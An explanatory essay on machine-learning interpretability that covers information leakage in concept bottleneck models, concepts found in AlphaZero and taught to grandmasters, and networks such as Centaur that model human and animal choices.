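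Training can encourage this. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a bottleneck:

- *Independent* training teaches g to predict the true concepts and separately teaches f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- *Sequential* training teaches g first, then teaches f using the scores that g produces.
- *Joint* training teaches both at once, so g can improve the final label by putting extra information into its scores.

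Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested joint training on the knee x-rays by reducing the bottleneck to a single concept. The true value of one concept predicts the arthritis grade poorly, with typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with only one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten. The score named after one symptom evidently also contained much of the information about the grade. Independently trained models did not show this advantage.

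Leakage can occur even when g learns nothing about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. They first trained g on these concepts, then trained f to say whether a digit was odd or even. Concepts that are always false can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones, so f should have been no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy, but it reached 69%.

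This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so some digits are classified as "not a 4" more confidently than others. Those small differences contain information about the digit's shape, and f learned to use them.

The labels can also cause leakage. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) examined models trained on chest x-rays. When every image with the same diagnosis had the same concept labels, the models used the same parts of the image to predict all the concepts. The melanoma annotations may have a similar problem, because a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may look harder for melanoma criteria and find more of them. A network trained on those annotations could learn to detect melanoma in general and output that one signal as several different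 criteria.

The 2024 melanoma system is well protected against the other kinds of leakage. Its training never rewarded it for the diagnosis, and its rule counts detected criteria and ignores small differences in their scores. The penalty on heat maps also pushes each criterion towards its own region. New annotations from dermatologists who do not know the diagnoses would show how much the annotators' knowledge matters. Editing one criterion out of a photograph and checking that only its score falls would test more directly whether each score measures the criterion it is named after.

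### Remedies, and a dispute about whether leakage is always bad

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to f. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that a model with such "hard" concepts and independent training by definition cannot leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Rounding removes the extra information in each score's exact value, but ten yes-or-no answers still allow 1,024 combinations, and a flexible f can learn what tends to go with each combination.

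Other remedies have worked less well. One is to give the model extra, unnamed concepts to capture whatever the named ones leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on an artificial task that depended on three independent concepts, only two of which were named. The model did not reliably learn the missing concept in the extra slot, and the named scores still contained information about it. Training the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still contain a lot of information about each other.

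Parisini and colleagues proposed a way to measure the problem. They use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if its predicted score reveals more about the label than its true value does:

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

In their tests, this measure predicted how models would behave when people corrected the models' concepts. But a low value does not guarantee that a model's reasons are faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the measure for four designs. One scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores did not need to carry hidden information.

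Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger of leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the tumour sample, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the hidden information about spread, so the new recommendation may make no medical sense.

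Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reaches a different conclusion about similar situations. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles but its concepts don't include scales, a strict bottleneck will make it inaccurate. He argues that some leakage is then benign, as long as the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts. To achieve this, training should also reward correct labels when all the concepts have their true values. He adds that no concept model can fully explain the label if its list is incomplete, with or without leakage.

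This is a good defence of leakage in a tool whose users mainly want accurate answers that they can correct, but a less convincing defence of the model's explanations. A strict bottleneck with a missing concept makes more mistakes, but its label depends only on the concepts it reports. A model with benign leakage gets more cases right by also using evidence that its explanation leaves out. That could be acceptable in a clinic if the screen showed the doctor how much of the diagnosis came from evidence outside the named concepts.

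### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that training a network on human criteria may stop it from using patterns that people have not noticed. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, start from the opposite end. They train an ordinary network first, find out which features it has learned, and then look for names:

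1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activations into simpler parts. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features, chosen from a long list. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises using many features at once.
2. A language model that accepts images, GPT-4.1, sees ten images in which a feature is strong and ten in which it is absent, and proposes a short name.
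3. The same language model labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept, marking whether it is present.
4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's activations, and a simple classifier adds up the concept scores, multiplied by weights, to choose the final label.

To limit leakage, the team adjusts the last step so that about five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a decision. With this limit, the model was 72.8% accurate on a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven possible diagnoses. The best competing concept model reached 64.6%, and the original network 79.4%. On birds, the new model came closer to the original, with 73.7% accuracy against 76.7%.

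De Santis and colleagues also checked how much the names matter by replacing the concepts with random words. An earlier method looked for each concept only in images of the classes it was supposed to describe. With that method, random words did about as well as an unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per decision, because learning a word that appears only with one species is nearly the same as learning the species. The new method labels images from all classes, and its real concepts clearly beat random words when a decision used three to five of them, but not when it used ten or more. The limit of five therefore reduces leakage as well as keeping explanations short, but it doesn't eliminate leakage, since random words still did far better than chance even under tight limits.

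The method keeps the original network's earlier layers but replaces its final decision step, so the explanations describe the decisions of a new and somewhat less accurate model. Where the two models disagree, the new model's reasons cannot explain the original's answer. The method therefore does something slightly different from the aim De Santis described in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, which was to be able to "read the minds" of vision models.

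The names are also uncertain. De Santis and colleagues call each one a hypothesis about what a feature responds to, so they train a new layer on the labelled images instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. Some of the names for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. The team suspects that highlighting the skin around the mole changed how the skin looked in the images shown to GPT-4.1, and that the model gave too much weight to its appearance.

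In one of their skin examples, the model wrongly diagnosed a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, with "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as a main reason. When the researchers set the score for that feature to zero, the model switched to the correct diagnosis. The score was therefore necessary for the mistake, but the intervention doesn't establish that the score responds to ovoid nests, because the layer that computes it is still a black box.

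## Chess concepts found inside AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The melanoma systems' explanations use only reasons that dermatologists had already named, but AlphaZero, a chess program built by DeepMind, may have learned categories that nobody has named. It trained by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such categories in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They taught with chess puzzles and never told the players what the categories were.

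AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore continuations and choose a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

Earlier work had found familiar concepts in the network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program that evaluates positions with a human-written formula covering features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team trained separate probes for each layer and for versions of the network saved at different points in its million training steps, then compared them to see where in the network and when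 in training each concept became detectable.

Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier. The team also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. By 128,000 steps, this gave roughly the piece values that beginners learn. Before seeing any of these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, judged games between saved versions. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, and he thought the main difference was that it understood what pieces are worth.

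McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation. Probes can also detect only concepts that someone has already defined. Most of the concepts the team tested became no easier to detect after about the tenth of the network's 20 layers, so the later layers were used either to choose the move or to compute something the team had not tested for. When the team decomposed the activations without predefined concepts, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

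### From two lines of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues started with those later layers. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a feature, a vector v with one number for every unit in a layer. To avoid simple ideas, they chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on chess's Elo scale, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the other.

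For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. The concept's score in a position, written v·z, is a weighted sum like those in Gallant's network, with the numbers in v as the weights. The method then solves this problem:

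minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to make v sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. As stated, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint and give the smallest possible sum, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two scores.

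Suppose a layer has only two units. The preferred line produces the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the worse line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 3). If the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at each step, the constraints are 2v₁ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second unit no weight. The preferred line then scores 1.5 and 2, and the worse line scores 0.5 and 1.

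Schut and colleagues add constraints from worse lines that branch off after the first move or later. They also reverse the inequality to look for plans that prevent something, since a player may choose a line to keep a concept's score low.

A vector that satisfies all these constraints may still have little meaning. The layers Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units each, so many vectors can separate a handful of lines from one position. They expected some, perhaps many, of their candidates to be familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, so they put the candidates through two filters.

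### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether a concept helps another program to play. It relies on prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a worse one at every step. The procedure has four stages:

1. Find prototypes of the concept and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a student, which is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. It is the latest version whose favourite move matches the final version's in fewer than 20% of the test positions.
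3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Measure how often the two now prefer the same move on the test set.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts whose results the team published, the student reached after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

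Students trained on the prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. Evidently, part of the prototypes' value was that they taught chess better in general, which makes it harder to claim that a student who improves has learned one particular concept. The same problem arises with the grandmasters.

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857. In the layer that chooses moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from human games, so the difference arises inside the network.

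The team then ranked the main directions in each set of activations and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k of them:

novelty = (squared error using k human directions) − (squared error using k AlphaZero directions)

If v is (3, 4), with (1, 0) as the only human direction and (0, 1) as the only AlphaZero direction, the best reconstructions are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their squared errors are 16 and 9, so the novelty is 7. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k the team tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 that entered the first filter.

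A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. Human players may still know the concept but rarely use it, or consider it and wrongly reject it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective. They think a concept built from familiar ideas, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

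### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one published puzzle, White is about to play the ninth move. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, which gives the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

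This matters several moves later, when White trades its queen for a knight and a bishop in AlphaZero's line, giving up nine points for six by the usual count. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

This position is a prototype only if its lines satisfy the inequalities for the concept's vector. If the worse line starts with the bishop going to e3, the concept must score at least as high after the move to g5 as after the move to e3. The same must hold after Black's reply in each line, and so on to the end of the comparison.

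A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a modest queen move that prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and later called the idea "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that the similarity between the two positions may not be immediately clear.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, gives another reason for the bishop move. After the natural move, Black can trade knights, reposition another knight, push a pawn to f5 and get a good position. With a pawn already on h6, that push is weaker. A player could therefore find AlphaZero's move without thinking of the queen sacrifice. The article also suggests that grandmasters often know the relevant concept but miss a critical move in the variations, because they don't calculate as well as AlphaZero.

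### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom Schut and colleagues describe as former or current world champions. Kramnik, at least, knew AlphaZero's play well, because he had co-written the earlier paper on it.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. Each player received different concepts because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible. In the first phase, players chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

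| Grandmaster | Correct before learning | Correct after learning | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper lists the last gain as 6%, but going from 6 of 16 (37.5%) to 7 of 15 (46.7%) is a gain of 9.2 percentage points. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The first player accounts for almost half of the increase.

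Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in that average) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, and even the most uniform changes that fit the published counts give a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would still be significant at that value, but the counts also allow more uneven changes that would make it insignificant. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

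Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. The study had no control group, so it can't distinguish the effect of seeing AlphaZero's lines from the effect of practicing this type of puzzle. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phases, so the later ones were no easier on average, but with only four per concept in each phase, a player could easily have received an easier set in the later phase.

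Schut and colleagues note that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions knows that the obvious attacking move is often wrong, and can use that knowledge on any puzzle in the set. The researchers reply that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas and are therefore harder to prime. That is reasonable, but one of these players had just scored zero out of 12. Training on prototypes also improved the student networks' play on unrelated positions, so the players' gains could also reflect something more general than the concepts they were taught.

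Because each player studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each player in the third phase on some puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. If players improved as much on those puzzles as on the ones from their own concepts, that would point to priming or practice. Greater improvement on their own concepts would be evidence that they had learned them.

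Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed for firm statistical conclusions. Still, it shows that a method with no predefined list of concepts can find positions that challenge the best players in the world, and that these players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its lines. It does not establish whether they learned the 13 concepts, a few of them, or a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

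### Explanation by example

Schut and colleagues chose puzzles partly because a written explanation can go wrong in ways that an example cannot. The lines they showed came from AlphaZero's search, so the players saw exactly what it would play. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme. People can learn a category better from examples than from a description, as those who sorted digital embryos did.

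However, a learner who sees an example must still work out what applies to the next case. The bishop puzzle could illustrate provoking a weakness before retreating, giving up the queen for long-term gain, or preventing a pawn advance. The players had little help choosing among these, because nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether a person understands a machine's concept. The person predicts the concept's value for a new input x, and the researcher compares this prediction with the true value f(x) computed from the machine. In one example, a person would have to recognise an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23" in new positions. The grandmasters chose moves instead, and a player can choose the right move for another reason or recognise the concept and still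 miscalculate. Asking them to group unlabelled puzzles by concept would have come closer to testing what they had learned.

Schut and colleagues state that their method "does not provide a written description" of the vectors it finds, and that their own descriptions may not fully capture a concept. They write that the concept behind the bishop puzzle seems to involve using tactical ideas and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This interpretation is based on a few positions and is broad enough to fit much good chess.

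Schut and colleagues also built a graph that links the new concepts to human ones. The concept behind the bishop puzzle has a positive link to "space", the territory that a player controls, and a negative link from it. They take this to mean that the plan gains space, and that gaining space is easier for a player who starts with little. But they interpreted the links this way after seeing them. If both links had been positive, someone could have said that the plan suits players who already have space and want more. A fairer test would be to predict from the description which new positions score highly on the concept's vector, and then compute the scores.

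The players' comments are even further removed from the vector. One player explained that White's queen move stops an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares the pawn sacrifice. This expert-like explanation may well be correct, but the player got it from the board and AlphaZero's line, without access to the activations, so it has the same standing as any good annotator's comment on a strong move.

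*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts, and cites the grandmaster study as evidence that such concepts can be "alien, but learnable". Schut and colleagues agree that a truly new concept may need a new term, since describing it in existing words will make it resemble something familiar. But a new word is useful only if the people who use it agree on which positions it covers, and the study could not provide evidence of such agreement because its four players studied different concepts.

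Other researchers have tried to generate sentences about chess programs from different material. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) extracts vectors from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, and gives a language model the most relevant concepts to guide its commentary. These concepts come from Stockfish's list, so experts had defined them in advance. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), a language model receives lines calculated by a chess program and has to describe the plan well enough for another player to follow it. Such a description could be an excellent lesson, but it explains the moves rather than the state of a network that chose them.

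### Later searches inside chess networks

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the sparse-vector method to a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They looked for six human concepts, such as a knight on a strong outpost. Accuracy in detecting them was typically 80–85% in early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18 (chance is 50%). They conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations. The results also fit McGrath and colleagues' more modest explanation that the late layers may just compute the move, which may no longer require the concepts in a form that a simple vector can read.

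Lomasov and colleagues also tested their vectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, which makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but they had fitted the vectors to standard chess, and the network might represent outposts in Chess960 along a somewhat different direction. Vectors fitted only to Chess960 scored about the same (72.5%), but the team had just 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

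None of these results shows that a concept influences the choice of move. Schut and colleagues selected new concepts whose vectors separate good lines from bad ones and pick out useful training positions. They did not report testing whether changing AlphaZero's activations along one of these vectors would change its move. The distinction between representing a concept and using it to choose a move matters in chess networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites Jenner and colleagues' finding that Leela had learned to look ahead, whereas *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

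More recent work does include interventions. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. It checks the resulting features against 93 labelled chess concepts, then changes features to steer the network's play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace parts of Leela with simpler, sparse approximations and trace pathways that correspond to tactical considerations. They then use interventions to check their account of how the network computes.

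A similar experiment could show whether AlphaZero's preference for the bishop move depends on the vector that Schut and colleagues found. Outside researchers cannot run it, because AlphaZero's code is proprietary.

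## Models of human minds learned from choices and brain scans

An explanation of AlphaZero only has to be true of AlphaZero, but psychologists and neuroscientists also train networks to model the minds of people and animals, and they interpret these networks to learn about those minds. Such an interpretation can misdescribe the network. Even a correct description of the network can mislead if the person or animal makes the same choices in a different way.

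### Tiny networks and a monkey's choices

In a common experiment, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point the probabilities swap without warning. Psychologists usually explain the monkey's choices by writing a learning rule and adjusting it by hand until it fits. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead trained recurrent networks to find the rule. A recurrent network carries activity from one step to the next, so it can retain information about earlier trials. After each trial, it receives the monkey's action and the result, updates its units, and computes the probability of each next action. Training fits those probabilities to the monkey's choices.

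Many of the networks had only one to four units. With one unit, everything the network retains about the past comes down to its current preference, which the team measures as

L = log(probability of A₁ / probability of A₂)

L is zero when the options A₁ and A₂ are equally likely and positive when A₁ is more likely. The team then plots the change in L after each trial against L before it, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. Where a curve crosses zero, that combination leaves the preference unchanged, and repeating it usually moves the preference towards that point.

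A standard reward-learning rule moves the preference a fixed fraction α of the way towards a target:

change in L = α × (target − L)

Suppose α is 0.2 and the target is 3 after a reward for A₁, −3 after a reward for A₂, and 0 after no reward. An animal with L = 1 chooses A₁ about 73% of the time. A reward for A₁ raises L by 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, which makes A₁ 80% likely on the next trial. No reward lowers L by 0.2, and a reward for A₂ lowers it by 0.8. On the plot, this rule produces parallel straight lines that cross zero at 3, 0 and −3.

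The units that Ji-An and colleagues used update in nearly the same way, except that a gate takes the place of α. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current state and the latest trial. If the gate never varies, the unit can follow the standard rule exactly. Suppose instead that training produced these gates for a reward for A₁, with the target still at 3:

| L before the reward | Change under the standard rule | Gate | Change in the network |
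|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The network's points lie on a curve. Dividing each change by the distance to the target recovers the gate, so anyone can see from the plot that this network learns faster from unexpected rewards.

The plots can also distinguish between rival accounts of an animal's behaviour. A monkey that understood the task could use Bayesian inference to work out from each result which option is currently better. For such a monkey, getting nothing from A₁ is as informative as getting a reward from A₂, because each result has a probability of 0.7 if A₂ is better and 0.3 if A₁ is. The curves for these two results should therefore coincide, but they did not in the one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys. Trials without a reward pulled the preference towards zero, and unexpected rewards changed it a lot, as in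 the standard reward-learning rule. But the curves also bent, and repeated rewards led to a stronger preference for one option than for the other. None of the hand-written models had these properties.

### How well the tiny networks predicted, and what that supports

Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 hand-written models on five sets of animal data, using trials held out from training. A network predicted best on every set. Two units were enough for the monkeys, while four gave the best results for 17 mice in a harder task, where both the rewards and the consequences of each action could change. The team acknowledges that some improvements were small.

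A network also beat every hand-written model with the same number of changing variables. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, since one with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the hand-written models have 2 to 10 parameters. But the extra weights did not seem to cause overfitting. When the researchers simulated animals that followed known rules, the networks predicted the choices as well as the true rule did, but no better.

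The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the hand-written models, and people in experiments usually complete far fewer. For three human tasks with 150 to 200 trials per person, the team first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to copy the large one's probabilities. A pattern in one person's network may therefore come partly from other people. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people best, but they are too large for a simple plot. The team summarised them with regressions, which only approximate how the networks' preferences change.

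The most convincing interpretation comes from a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the other option, whereas conventional rules let values fade to zero. When the researchers added this drift to a reward-learning rule, the rule predicted choices better than the conventional version and almost as well as the network. This improvement suggests that they interpreted the network correctly.

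The same approach corrected an interpretation of an artificial agent. Earlier researchers had looked at how often the agent repeated its choices and concluded that it updated the values of its actions using a model of how those actions lead to outcomes. But the agent's plot looked much more like that of Bayesian inference.

These results concern how choices depend on past rewards, and a brain could produce the same dependence in many ways.

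### Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build one model for many kinds of experiment. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including the instructions and every choice. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, and called the result Centaur. The fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

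The team scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
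| Familiar task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models on new participants in all but one experiment. Some of its advantage may come from its input text, which includes everything the participant has done so far. It can use this to adjust to the individual, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. The specialised model was also a weak competitor in the task with three options, since its parameters came from a task with two. Guessing at random among three options would score 1.10.

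Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a participant from start to finish, because a model that sees the person's real choices can recover from its own mistakes. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own previous responses in three types of experiment. In one that measures how people explore uncertain options, Centaur scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Musslick (2025) applied a stricter standard, requiring a simulator to reproduce known effects across many tasks and generalise beyond known experiments. By that standard, Centaur was a significant step in prediction but not yet a reliable substitute for participants.

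### Finding a readable strategy with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a human-readable theory. They chose an experiment in which participants saw whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, rated each of two products positively, and then picked the better product.

1. The team gave the choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain them. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
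2. They turned this sentence into a formula. It fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.
3. They examined the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the participant had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert.
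4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best experts. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

The final formula mixes two sets of weights for the four experts. Counting gives each expert a weight of 1, while following the best experts gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A number σ between 0 and 1 is the share given to the second set, and 1 − σ is the share given to counting. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. Product A scores 1 whatever σ is, and product B scores 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ). With σ = 0.8, B scores 0.7, so the formula ranks A higher. Strict counting would have put B ahead by two ratings to one.

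Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than adding up weighted ratings, but their formula is itself a weighted sum, because averaging two sets of weights produces another set of weights. When σ = 0.8, those weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The formula fits better than the original study's weighted sum, whose weights were fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A person who mixes two strategies would make the same choices as a person who trusts the later experts much less, so these data cannot show which one people do.

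Centaur also did not explain anything in this procedure. DeepSeek-R1 suggested the strategy, the researchers corrected it, and Centaur identified choices that a better theory should be able to predict. The final formula describes the participants. Nobody compared it with Centaur's activations, so it is unknown whether Centaur computes anything similar.

### The dispute over prediction and explanation

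Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value the dataset but criticize the model. They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They also argue that it lacks basic human cognitive limits, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. They add that even a model that behaved like a person in those cases might provide no theoretical insight, since a model can predict behavior without explaining it.

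The best-known example of a missing limit is short-term memory. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. Centaur's reaction times were also very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a response predicted how long people took to make it, but a model can be a good statistical predictor of human reaction times without producing humanlike ones when asked to simulate them.

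Binz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made Centaur's activations better at predicting participants' brain activity. This is weak evidence that the model and the brain work alike, because a regression can use any information in the activations that happens to correlate with brain activity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the more general inference from similar behaviour to similar mechanisms.

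The product-ratings case study is the closest thing to a reply in the original paper. Researchers used an opaque model to find how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where their theory failed, and then improved the theory. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so they do not present the model as a finished explanation. This answers the claim that Centaur cannot contribute to theory, but not the objection about memory. A model without human limits could lead researchers to patterns that no human mind produces, so they still have to check what they find against real choices, as Binz and colleagues did. Other scientists are more favourable than Bowers. Katherine Storrs, who studies vision with computational models, told *Science* that the paper makes some unjustified claims but that the work may prove valuable in the long run.

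### Rewarding a language model for predictions that follow its reasoning

Two of Centaur's co-authors, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Wilson, also worked on *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers say that models like Centaur have limited explanatory power, and they tried to get both predictions and explanations from one model. They trained a smaller language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to write out its reasoning before predicting how people would choose between gambles.

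One problem offers $27 for certain, or a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people took it. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, and each received a reward of

1 − |predicted share choosing the gamble − actual share|

A prediction of 60% would earn 0.89 here. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the 12. Answers also earned a small reward for putting the reasoning before the prediction, but none for the quality of the reasoning.

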